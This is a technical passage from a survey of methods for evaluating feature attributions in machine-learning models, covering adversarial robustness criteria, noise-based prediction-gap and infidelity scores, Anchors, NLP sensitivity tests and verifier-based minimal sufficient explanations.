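A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and decides by whether the total is above a threshold. Let m be the distance between the current score and the threshold, and write ε_S for Robustness-S. A change δ to the features in S moves the score by Σ w_i δ_i, summed over S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum is at most ‖w_S‖ × ‖δ‖, where ‖w_S‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in S. The score has to move by m, so ‖δ‖ must be at least m/‖w_S‖. A change proportional to the weights achieves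 this minimum, so

ε_S = m / ‖w_S‖

if reaching the threshold counts as a flip. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give a more general formula that also covers directions mixing several features.

Since m is the same for every S, only the weights matter. The set of K features with the largest absolute weights has the lowest Robustness-S_r. It leaves out the features with the smallest absolute weights, so it also has the highest Robustness-S̄_r. The sign of a weight makes no difference, because the search can move a feature in either direction.

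The squared weights inside and outside S add up to the total for U, the set of all features. Dividing each sum by m² gives

1/ε_S² + 1/ε_S̄² = 1/ε_U²

This follows in one step from a ratio in Fawzi and colleagues' proof. The right side doesn't depend on S, so if one of the two values falls, the other must rise. For any one input to a two-class linear model, the two criteria therefore agree on which of two sets is better, so the second adds no information to the first.

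The two criteria can still rank methods differently when averaged over several inputs. Suppose ε_U is 1 for each of two images. One method has Robustness-S_r values of 1.1 and 3.0, and another has 1.9 for both. Lower is better on this criterion, so the second method has the better average, 1.90 against 2.05. The identity gives Robustness-S̄_r values of 2.40 and 1.06 for the first method and 1.18 twice for the second. Higher is better on this criterion, so the first method has the better average, 1.73 against 1.18.

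In the next example the weights are (4, 2, 2, 1), the input is (0, 3, 1, 2) and the threshold is 0. The score is 10, so m is also 10.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Robustness of the feature | Robustness of the other three | Drop in score when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 10.00 | 2.04 | 2 |

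Feature 1 ranks first on both robustness criteria. A deletion test with a zero reference ranks feature 2 first, because feature 1 is already 0 and deleting it has no effect. Sometimes the robustness ranking is more useful. Suppose feature 1 is the number of missed payments on a loan application and its weight is −4, which leaves the robustness values unchanged. An applicant with no missed payments is approved but would have been refused with three, so it makes sense to rank the feature first.

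However, the robustness criteria do not depend on which features produced the score. The input (2.5, 0, 0, 0) also scores 10 and gets the same robustness values, although feature 1 now supplies the whole score instead of none of it. In a two-class linear model, the best ranking orders features by absolute gradient, so it is the same for every input. Fong and Vedaldi's objection to gradients as saliency therefore applies to these criteria too. Hsieh and colleagues' MNIST network is only roughly linear, even close to an input. If it were exactly linear, small changes to the image would never alter the gradient's top-ranked pixels. Hsieh and colleagues searched for changes of size at most 0.1 to MNIST digits that altered the top 20% of pixels as much as possible. They report a sensitivity of 0.45 for the gradient and 0.61 for Greedy-AS, on a scale where 0 means the same set and 1 means no overlap.

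The formula also lets a feature take any value. With the original weight of +4, flipping the decision by changing only feature 1 means lowering that feature to −2.5, which can't be done if negative values are impossible. Changing the other three features can still bring the score down to the threshold, but only by setting them all to 0, a change of size 3.74. An evaluator who wants to consider only possible inputs has to add such limits to the search, and then the feature values do affect the result.

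### Units and norms

Suppose feature 4 is a length of 2 millimetres, and the developer switches to centimetres. Its value becomes 0.2 and its weight becomes 10. The model makes the same decision for every object, but the robustness of feature 4 drops from 10 to 1, which moves it from last place to first. If an attribution still ranks feature 1 first, its Robustness-S̄_r drops from 3.33 to 0.96. The deletion result doesn't change, since setting feature 4 to 0 still removes 2 points.

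This is a serious problem for tabular data, where the model provides no way to convert dollars of income into years of age. Pixels share a unit, so image rankings are less affected, but preprocessing still changes the distances. Hsieh and colleagues scaled ImageNet pixels to between 0 and 1, then subtracted a mean and divided the three colour channels by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. These divisors are almost equal, so they hardly affect the ranking. But a change of 1 after this step is about 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, so comparing ImageNet and MNIST distances requires knowing at which stage of preprocessing the evaluator measured them.

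One remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. The result then depends on the dataset instead of the original unit, and a feature that rarely varies will count for less. The adversarial test needs no replacement value, but the evaluator still has to decide which changes to different features count as equally large.

The choice of norm matters too. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derive the distance to a linear boundary for the whole family of L_p norms. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the L∞ norm takes only the largest single change. Applying their formulas to the features in S gives m divided by the largest absolute weight for L1, and m divided by the sum of the absolute weights for L∞. With the original units, the example becomes:

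| Norm | Robustness of feature 1 | Robustness of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| L2 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| L∞ | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Ranking the features by absolute weight is optimal under all three norms. But under L∞, flipping the decision takes a smaller change to the three "irrelevant" features than to feature 1, because L∞ counts only the largest change to any single feature, while L1 adds up the changes to all of them. Franceschi and colleagues point out that rotating the axes leaves L2 distances the same but can alter the others. Changing a feature's unit can still alter L2 distances, since it stretches one axis rather than rotating them all.

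### How much a fixed set can protect

Suppose all the weights are equal and S_r holds a fraction k of the features. The search can still use the remaining 1 − k, so

ε_S̄ = ε_U / √(1 − k)

Fixing 5% of the features makes the smallest change only 1.03 times as large as when nothing is fixed. Fixing 45% makes it 1.35 times as large, and making it ten times as large requires fixing 99%. Hsieh and colleagues measured sets of 5% to 45%, so in a model like this, fixing the features picked by even a perfectly accurate attribution would seem to protect the decision very little.

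Fawzi and colleagues found a similar square-root law for deep networks. They confined the search to a random subspace with q of the d dimensions and predicted that the smallest change would grow by a factor of √(d/q). For 1% of the dimensions, that factor is 10. The measured averages for four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ranged from 10.4 to 11.0. Their theory requires the decision boundary to be nearly flat, and they took the close match as a sign that it is.

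A random subspace blends all the pixels, so it always contains some of the directions the network is sensitive to, whereas a random set of pixels may miss the important ones. If the weights were equal, Robustness-S_r for a random order should be 1.94 times Robustness-S̄_r when both are averaged over sets of 5% to 45% of the pixels. Hsieh and colleagues' results for random orderings allow a rough comparison, with measured ratios of 3.0 on MNIST and 3.1 on ImageNet. The ratios may be higher because the networks depend heavily on a few pixels, which small random sets often miss. The boundary could also be curved, or the attack could work less well on small sets, and the published averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

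Robustness-S̄_r depends so strongly on the size of the set that a value means little without the value for a random set of the same size. On ImageNet, the gradient's area was 1.51 times that of the random order, while SHAP's was 1.02 times, so fixing SHAP's top pixels protected the decision hardly more than fixing random ones.

The linear formula also helps interpret the finding that Robustness-S̄_r was lower than Robustness-S_r for every method on ImageNet. In a linear model, Robustness-S̄_r is higher only if S_r holds more than half of the total squared weight. When a model's reliance is spread over many pixels, there may be no set of 5% to 45% of the pixels that holds this much, so a lower Robustness-S̄_r doesn't show that the map is wrong.

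### Redundant features and jointly needed ones

The criteria can give different results when features interact. Take the input (1, 1) and a model that gives a positive decision when its output is above 0.5. If the output is max(x₁, x₂), lowering only one feature never flips the decision, because the other keeps the output at 1. Lowering both to 0.5 flips it, and that change has size √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

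If the output is min(x₁, x₂), the decision needs both features, and lowering either one to 0.5 flips it. The table shows the scores of an attribution that marks only x₁ as relevant.

| Output | Robustness-S_r (lower is better) | Robustness-S̄_r (higher is better) | Every feature free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | infinite | infinite | 0.71 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the maximum, x₁ is sufficient but not necessary, so an attribution that marks only x₁ has the best possible Robustness-S̄_r and the worst possible Robustness-S_r. With the minimum, x₁ is necessary but not sufficient, and the scores are reversed. If K is 2, the attribution can mark both features and get the best possible score on both criteria, so part of the conflict comes from requiring too small a set.

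The linear identity fails in opposite directions for the maximum and the minimum. The sum 1/ε_S² + 1/ε_S̄² is 0 for the maximum, where 1/ε_U² is 2, and 8 for the minimum, where 1/ε_U² is 4. An evaluator could therefore run a third search with every feature free and compare the sum with 1/ε_U². A smaller sum would suggest that the two sets can replace each other, and a larger one would suggest that the decision requires both. A small mismatch could just be an error in the search.

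Even a linear classifier can behave like the minimum if it has more than two classes. Suppose lowering x₁ by 1 changes "robin" to "thrush", and lowering x₂ by 1 changes it to "wren". The smallest change is then 1 whether the search can change x₁, x₂ or both. The identity still holds for each of the other classes, so it applies to the targeted version of Robustness-S. In the untargeted version, the class reached by the smallest change can depend on the set.

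When features interact, the two criteria can also select different features for the same input. Suppose the output is min(max(x₁, x₂), x₃), the input is (1, 1, 3), and the threshold is the same 0.5.

| Feature marked as relevant | Robustness-S_r | Robustness-S̄_r |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | infinite | 2.50 |
| x₃ | 2.50 | 0.71 |

x₃ scores best on Robustness-S_r because it is the only feature that can flip the decision alone, but x₁ or x₂ scores best on Robustness-S̄_r because fixing either one rules out an easy way to flip the decision, lowering both. The two criteria also give different rankings in Hsieh and colleagues' MNIST results, where learned masks score slightly better than SHAP on Robustness-S̄_r but much worse on Robustness-S_r. Redundant strokes could explain this, though averaging over images could also contribute.

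### Networks trained on logical functions

The maximum and the minimum correspond to the logical functions OR and AND. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, trained small networks on combinations of such functions to test attributions against a known answer. They could list every possible combination of input values, and they added some inputs that never affect the result. One true input is enough to establish that an OR is true, but all the inputs are needed to establish that an AND is true. The reverse holds for false outputs, where one false input is enough for an AND but all the inputs are needed for an OR.

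Their main test checks whether a method ranks the needed inputs above all the irrelevant ones. The needed inputs are a smallest set that establishes the answer, so the test measures sufficiency and is closer to Robustness-S̄_r than to Robustness-S_r. They chose not to remove the most relevant inputs first because doing so may leave redundant information in place.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) extended the experiment to 21 datasets and 14 attribution methods, including datasets with a single function of four inputs. The main results use only networks that answered every held-out example correctly. Even so, every method often ranked a needed input below an irrelevant one. Integrated gradients did best, failing on an average of 26% of examples. KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP by sampling, failed on 45%, and the worst method, a version of LRP for transformers,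 failed on 53%. All the methods did poorly on XOR, which in these experiments is true when exactly one input is true.

Many methods did worse when the answer needed all the inputs together than when the inputs were redundant, though Grad-CAM and a variant of it did the opposite. The scoring may partly explain this gap, because a method only has to find one of the redundant inputs. The gap was smaller on a second measure, which counted every input with relevant information.

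For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller also tried three ways of handling negative scores (keeping them, setting them to zero and taking absolute values) and used whichever worked best on the main test. Absolute values were best for integrated gradients, which fits the linear result that the sign of a weight doesn't matter. KernelSHAP did best with negative scores set to zero, so the result isn't general. Choosing the treatment by its results should make every method look better than it is, but none passed.

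Schwenke and Atzmueller then masked every input that scored no higher than the best-scoring irrelevant one and trained new networks on what remained. These networks were often more accurate than the remaining inputs could logically justify. The average gap ranged from 22 to 54 percentage points, depending on the method. Guessing from the known frequencies of true and false outputs could explain much of this gap, but an average of 4 to 21 points remained. They conclude that the pattern of masked inputs contains information about the answer, so the leakage that Rong and colleagues found with images occurs even in this simple task.

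These experiments did not measure Robustness-S, and knowing the logical function is not enough to predict it. The networks with two-valued inputs were trained only on −1 for false and 1 for true, so the training data don't determine what happens between or beyond these values. For example, a network can learn OR for two inputs by testing either max(x₁, x₂) > 0 or x₁ + x₂ > −1. At the input (1, 1), changing x₁ alone never flips the first test, so the robustness of x₁ is infinite. The second test flips when x₁ reaches −2, so the robustness is 3. Limiting the search to values between −1 and 1 removes this difference, because changing one input within that range flips neither test.

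Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that changing an irrelevant input alters the numerical output slightly, even when the network gets every answer right. If so, a search that changes many such inputs at once, or changes them by a large enough amount, might flip the decision even though none of them affects the logical answer.

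## Testing with random noise

An evaluator can test a set of features by adding random noise to them and averaging the effect on the output. An adversarial search instead looks for the most damaging change, which may be a combination of values that rarely occurs. The noise test needs no gradients, and its average converges as the number of draws grows, whereas an adversarial search can get stuck before it finds the most damaging change.

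### The prediction gap

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for tabular data, define two scores of this kind. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds noise to the relevant set, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds it to the irrelevant set:

PGI = E |f(x) − f(x + η_{S_r})|  and  PGU = E |f(x) − f(x + η_{S̄_r})|

Here f is the predicted probability, η_S is random noise that is zero outside S, and E is the average over draws. A good attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU. PGU is the most direct average-case test of the expectation that unimportant inputs should not matter. For one input, the procedure is:

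1. Keep the top k features at their original values.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the others, on a scale where every feature runs from 0 to 1. Flip discrete features with a probability of about 8%, which gives the same average size of change.
3. Record the absolute change in the probability, and average it over 100 draws.
4. Repeat for other values of k and take the area under the curve.

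These results are for a logistic regression that uses 13 features to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's coefficients serve as the correct answer.

| Ranking | PGU (lower is better) | PGI (higher is better) | Rank correlation with the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.065 | 0.124 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.125 | 0.062 | 0.32 |
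| Random | 0.130 | 0.043 | 0.00 |

SHAP does badly partly because its scores depend on each feature's current value. In a linear model, it multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from a reference, while noise has the same effect whatever the feature's current value. Integrated gradients tie with the gradient here only because Agarwal and colleagues omitted the usual multiplication by x_i − x′_i.

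LIME scores slightly better than the correct ranking, possibly because of how the test handles discrete features. Flipping a discrete feature changes it by the same average amount as adding Gaussian noise to a continuous one, but the flip has about eight times the variance, so discrete features have more influence when many features change together. On HELOC, a credit dataset with only continuous features, LIME and the gradient tie.

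Even the correct ranking has a PGU far above zero. Agarwal and colleagues describe the summary score as the area over all values of k, but judging by the scores for random rankings, the published tables seem to stop at about the top quarter of the features. A random top k shares k/13 of its features with the true top k on average. This averages 0.54 over all 13 values of k and 0.19 over k = 1 to 4, and the table reports 0.188. The same calculation fits HELOC. If the tables do stop there, at least nine of the 13 features always received noise, including some that matter. PGU can therefore show that one ranking leaves less influence outside the top k than another, but a PGU above zero doesn't show that a ranking is wrong.

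The size of the noise also matters. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) considers a model that outputs 1 when x₁ is above 0 and ignores x₂. A correct attribution ranks x₁ first, but PGI doesn't clearly score it higher. If x₁ is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise crosses the boundary about three times in ten million draws, so in practice both features have a PGI of zero. PGU fails in the same way, because an attribution that ranks x₁ as unimportant gets a perfect score. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise would cross the boundary in 16% of draws, but the paper argues that choosing the right amount of noise requires knowing in advance which explanation to expect. Robustness-S separates the two features without requiring a noise level, since it is 0.5 for x₁ and infinite for x₂.

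### Why a set can pass under noise and fail under attack

With many features, noise can miss a dependence even when the model has no sudden step. Take a linear model and add independent noise of standard deviation σ to the features in S. The variances add up, so the score shifts by about σ‖w_S‖, where ‖w_S‖ is again the length of the weight vector within S. The noise itself has a length of about σ√|S|, where |S| is the number of features. An attack of the same length can point all of its change in the direction of the weights, which shifts the score by

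σ√|S| × ‖w_S‖

This is √|S| times the typical shift under noise. Fawzi and colleagues' square-root law gives the same factor for a single random direction.

Suppose S contains 900 features with weights of 0.1, σ is 0.1, and the score is 3 above the threshold. Then ‖w_S‖ is 3, and the noise typically moves the score by 0.3. Flipping the decision would take a move of ten standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 10²³, so the set passes any noise test. An attack of the same length as the noise moves the score by 9. The smallest change that flips the decision has a length of 1 and lowers each feature by 0.033, a third of the noise's standard deviation.

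That change can happen without an attacker. If the features are pixels, darkening them all by 0.033 is enough. Independent noise hides the dependence because increases in some pixels cancel decreases in others, which doesn't happen when the lighting changes. So a set that passes the test with independent noise may still be unsafe to ignore, even under ordinary conditions.

The two tests can still give the same ranking of attributions. If PGU used the raw score of a linear model with continuous features, it would be about 0.8σ‖w_S̄‖. Robustness-S̄_r is m/‖w_S̄‖, where m is the distance to the threshold. For any one input, both depend on the attribution only through ‖w_S̄‖, so their rankings are identical.

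In other models the order can reverse. A feature whose step is far from the input, like x₁ above, has a PGU near zero but can flip the decision. A feature that only moves the probability between 0.7 and 0.9 would have a higher PGU, even though it never flips the decision.

### Scores that must predict the change

PGI and PGU use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also uses the sizes of the scores. It treats the attribution φ as a linear prediction of how the output will respond to a random change I, and measures the squared error:

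INFD(φ) = E_I [ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Lower infidelity is better. If the perturbation I changes only features with a score of zero, the predicted change in the output is zero, and any change counts as error. A feature with a small score can have a correspondingly small effect without counting as error. This avoids the problem with 1,000 features that contribute equally, because in a linear model a map that reports their equal weights has an infidelity of zero.

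For a linear model and independent noise, infidelity is σ²‖w − φ‖², where w is the model's weights, φ is the attributions, and σ² is the variance of the noise. With weights of (4, 2, 2, 1), scoring the last feature 0 instead of 1 adds σ² to the infidelity, while scoring the first feature 0 instead of 4 adds 16σ².

The choice of I determines how strict the test is. If I is always the difference between the input and one fixed reference, attribution scores have zero infidelity whenever they correctly predict the total change in output. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), with reference (0, 0), the scores (2, 0) correctly predict the total change of 2. Their infidelity is therefore zero, even though x₂ supplies half of the output and receives a score of 0.

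The choice of I also determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is the optimal attribution when I is a tiny change to one feature. For other distributions of I, multiplying each optimal score by the feature's value gives the Shapley value or the result of covering one feature at a time. In one MNIST test, I was the difference between the image and a noisy reference. The gradient had an infidelity of 4.12, integrated gradients 2.75, and the gradient with SmoothGrad 1.84. The attribution that minimises infidelity for this I scored 0.51, which is the lowest by construction. The remaining error suggests that no single set of linear scores describes the network well over changes this large.

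On ImageNet, where I removed square patches, Guided Backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, better than the gradient's 0.25 and integrated gradients' 0.24. Yet it failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomisation test. Scale may be part of the reason, since infidelity penalises a map whose values are all twice as large as they should be. A map of zeros would be a useful baseline. Its infidelity is the average squared change in the output, and a map that does no better gives no useful prediction of that change.

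Yeh and colleagues also tested infidelity with human participants. They trained two classifiers on pictures that paired a bird or a frog with a caption, one to rely on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then used attributions to guess whether each classifier relied on the image or the caption. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, 53% with integrated gradients and 47% with the gradient. The perturbation removed either the image or the caption, the same two options the participants chose between. Each percentage is based on only 32 answers.

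Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared error. They pick random subsets S of a fixed size, set the features in each to a reference value, and calculate

corr_S ( Σ_{i∈S} φ_i , f(x) − f(x with S at the reference) )

This faithfulness correlation is computed by replacing randomly chosen features with a fixed value. It is a weaker test of low-scored features than infidelity is. Adding 5 to every score raises each sum by the same amount, 5|S|, and leaves the correlation unchanged, so a score of zero has no special meaning. Low-scored features may affect the output as long as higher-scored ones affect it more. If every feature contributes equally to the output, a correct map gives every subset the same sum, and the correlation is undefined.

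The results depend heavily on the settings. These are the correlations for a network that predicts sepsis from MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records. "Shapley sampling" estimates Shapley values by random sampling.

| Subset size and reference | SHAP | Shapley sampling | Gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, zero | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 10, training average | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
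| 20, zero | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 20, training average | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

A different method did best in each of the four settings. On two smaller datasets, Bhatt and colleagues found that SHAP did best with both references. They sampled only some of the possible subsets and acknowledge that their estimates may be inaccurate, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

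### Features with a score of exactly zero

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, test zero scores directly. Let A₀ be the features to which the attribution gives a score of zero. Let X₀ be the features that have no effect on the model's expected error when they vary alone and the others keep their values. Non-sensitivity is the number of features that belong to one set but not the other:

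|A₀ △ X₀|

Suppose a model uses only features 1 and 2, and an attribution gives four features the scores 0.9, 0, 0.1 and 0.02. Then A₀ contains feature 2, and X₀ contains features 3 and 4. These three errors give a score of 3, where 0 is the best possible. Giving 0.02 to a useless feature counts as much as giving 0 to an essential one. Deep networks rarely ignore an input completely, so in practice the result can depend on how small a number the evaluator treats as zero.

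Testing features one at a time also fails when the features are redundant. If a model computes OR and both inputs are true, changing either one alone has no effect, so both belong to X₀. An attribution that gives both a score of zero gets a perfect result, while one that divides the credit between them gets the worst possible result.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose a second measure, effective complexity, partly to account for such interactions. It is the smallest k for which the expected error stays below a tolerance ε when the top k features are fixed and all the others vary together. In the OR example it is 1, because fixing either input is enough. The measure tests whether the top k features are sufficient, and the remaining features can still have some effect as long as their combined effect is small.

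### The precision of Anchors

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, applies a similar test to the predicted label. The method looks for a rule, such as "education is high school or lower", that is enough to fix the prediction. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which sets out an earlier version of the method, defines the precision of a rule A as

Precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A )

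where z is a random input. For text, the rule is a set of words, and z is a randomly altered copy of the text that still contains them. The usual threshold is 0.95, according to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022). Precision has to be estimated from samples, so the method accepts a rule only if its precision reaches the threshold with high probability. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the objective as finding the acceptable rule with the greatest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most inputs. The default text implementation looks for the shortest rule instead, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains, because shorter rules tend to have greater coverage.

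Features outside an anchor can therefore change the decision, as long as they rarely do. Suppose ten words lie outside the anchor, and the sampling keeps or replaces each with equal probability. Up to 51 of the 1,024 combinations can flip the prediction without taking the precision below 0.95, and an adversarial search would need to find only one of them.

The percentage also depends on how the method samples. Anchors treats words as independent, so it may give a lot of weight to texts nobody would write and little to likely ones.

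*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that every Anchors rule in its experiments had a local precision above 0.95. Anchors selects rules for high precision, so this result mainly confirms that its search works. Coverage was more informative, because a rule can keep its precision high by being so specific that it applies to few other inputs. Some rules for decision trees and random forests had relatively high coverage, but this did not hold for LightGBM, a more complex tree model.

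### Adversarial tests for text models

Random replacement suits text because there is no natural way to change a word slightly. The embeddings that represent words can be changed slightly, though, and Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) used this in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* to apply the adversarial approach to a wider range of language models. Like Hsieh and colleagues, they used PGD to change the embeddings of the top-ranked words. They call the resulting Robustness-S_r "sensitivity", and lower values are better.

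They also measured explanation stability by replacing words with synonyms that barely change the model's output, looking for the replacements that most alter the ranking of the words. Their experiments covered two sentiment datasets and one of news articles, with 200 test examples from each. These are the results for BERT, a pretrained language model, on SST-2, a set of film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
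|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.853 |
| Gradient | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.208 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| Random | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

The same paper introduces VaPGD, which runs PGD on the whole sentence within a fixed distance and scores each word by how far its embedding moved. VaPGD had the best sensitivity and stability on all three datasets, for both BERT and an older recurrent network, while LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients shared the best removal scores. The two sets of rankings differed more for the recurrent network. On Yelp reviews, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.780 and VaPGD only 0.166, but VaPGD had the better sensitivity, 8.94 against 12.39.

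VaPGD has the same advantage as Greedy-AS, since PGD both builds the explanation and scores it. VaPGD barely beats the plain gradient on SST-2, so most of its success there seems to come from using local gradients.

Yin and colleagues conclude that judgements of faithfulness can vary substantially with the criterion, and they advise choosing a method based on the notion of faithfulness that fits the goal. They don't claim their own criteria are perfect. They did not measure Robustness-S̄_r and tested the lower-ranked words only with the removal-based sufficiency score, so the experiments don't show whether small changes to "unimportant" words could flip these models' decisions.

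In one example, a model classified a review containing the word "hate" as positive. Removing the word made little difference, so it counts as unimportant in a removal test. But replacing it with a more negative verb might turn the prediction negative, so it counts as important in the sensitivity test. The word is like the black pixels that support the classification of a digit.

They also applied the test to a parser, a model that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the parser must attach "with" to either "saw" or "cat", and the noun "telescope" helps determine which. On 100 sentences with this kind of ambiguity, VaPGD again had the best sensitivity, 3.358 against 3.373 for the gradient and 10.928 for a random ranking. LIME had the best comprehensiveness.

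The parser's output remained about 95% similar to the original after adversarial changes to the embeddings, compared with about 80% after removing words. Yin and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the adversarial test for parsers, because removing a word breaks the structure being explained. Some of the difference comes from the test's design, however, since the adversarial search looks for the smallest change that alters the decision.

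## Proving that unimportant features cannot change the decision

Random-noise tests and adversarial searches can both miss a change that flips the decision. Only a proof can rule out every allowed change. It has to establish the strictest version of the assumption about unimportant inputs, which is that no allowed change to them alters the decision while the relevant set keeps its values.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin disease. An explanation may mark only the patient's lesions as important, even though the model gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions but different skin tones. Such an explanation is wrong and may hide a bias. An attempt to prove that the lesions alone determine the diagnosis would fail, provided that skin tone is among the features allowed to vary.

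### Minimal sufficient sets

Let x be the original input. A set of features S is sufficient in the strict sense if

f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z with z_i = x_i for all i in S

The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers look for a minimal sufficient set, one that stops being sufficient if any single feature is removed. Such a set is usually called an abductive explanation. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input can have several.

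This definition lets the other features take any value, however far from the original. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, add a limit ε on the size of the change:

f(z) = f(x) for every z with z_i = x_i for all i in S and ‖z − x‖_p ≤ ε

A minimal set that meets this condition is a distance-restricted abductive explanation. The condition holds for a relevant set S_r exactly when Robustness-S̄_r, measured with the same norm, is greater than ε. Proving the condition therefore certifies ε as a lower bound on Robustness-S̄_r. If an evaluator proves sufficiency at a radius of 1.0 and an attack flips the decision at 1.5, Robustness-S̄_r lies between 1.0 and 1.5.

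Huang and Marques-Silva also define a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that can change the decision while all other features stay fixed. S_r contains such a set exactly when Robustness-S_r is at most ε, so both criteria of Hsieh and colleagues have a yes-or-no counterpart in logic.

The running example is a model that outputs 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, with the input (1, 1, 1). If changes can be of any size, all three features must stay fixed, because changing any one of them can flip the decision. If the absolute changes can add up to at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can then rise only from 2 to 3, and it would have to exceed 4 to flip the decision.

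### Freeing one feature at a time

The basic algorithm uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within given limits.

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one more feature, and ask the verifier whether any change within the radius to the free features can flip the decision.
3. If no change can, leave the feature free. If some change can, fix the feature again.
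4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

The algorithm needs just one pass over the features. Freeing more features only adds ways to flip the decision, so a feature that it had to fix again would also fail a later test.

The order of testing can change the answer. Take the same model and let each feature change by up to 1.5. Testing the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives:

| Feature tested | Free during the test | Can the decision flip? | Outcome |
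|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | Yes, at x₁ = 2 | Fixed again |
| x₂ | x₂ | No, x₂ + x₃ is at most 3.5 | Stays free |
| x₃ | x₂ and x₃ | Yes, x₂ + x₃ can reach 5 | Fixed again |

The result is {x₁, x₃}. Testing x₃ before x₂ gives {x₁, x₂} instead. x₂ and x₃ play identical roles in the model, yet in each result one counts as relevant and the other as irrelevant. The proof shows only that x₂ can't flip the decision while x₃ stays fixed, so x₂ may still matter.

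The order can also change the size of the set. Suppose a linear model has weights of 3, 2 and 2, its score is 4.5 above the threshold, and each feature can change by up to 1. If the algorithm tests x₂ and x₃ first, it can free both, because together they lower the score by at most 4, and the set is {x₁}. If it tests x₁ first, it frees x₁ but then cannot free x₂ or x₃, because freeing either one as well could lower the score by 5. The set is then {x₂, x₃}. This set is minimal because the algorithm cannot remove either feature, but it has twice as many features as necessary and omits the one with the largest weight. A feature's absence from a minimal sufficient set is therefore poor evidence that it is unimportant.

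An evaluator can score an existing attribution without finding a minimal set. One query can establish whether the top K features are sufficient at radius ε. Because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, a binary search can find the smallest sufficient K, which takes about ten queries for a 784-pixel digit. Comparing attributions by that K would be a certified version of the sufficiency test.

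### How a verifier reaches its answer

The simplest verifiers calculate a range of possible values for every neuron. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate this with a small network and the input (0, 1, 1). They fix features 2 and 3 at 1 and let feature 1 vary between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron has weights of 2, 2 and 1, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Repeating this arithmetic up to the output gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient for class 2.

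If the ranges do overlap, the decision may still be safe. Suppose two neurons both equal x, which varies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1 because it treats the two neurons as if they varied independently. These errors build up from layer to layer.

A verifier that stops there is incomplete, because it sometimes returns "unknown". A complete verifier also splits the problem into cases. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so a verifier can consider each unit's two states separately. This gives an exact answer, but the problem is NP-complete, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units.

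When a verifier returns "unknown" or runs out of time, the algorithm fixes the feature again. The final set may then be larger than necessary, but it is certain to be sufficient, unlike a set checked only by attacks.

### From 20 units to image classifiers

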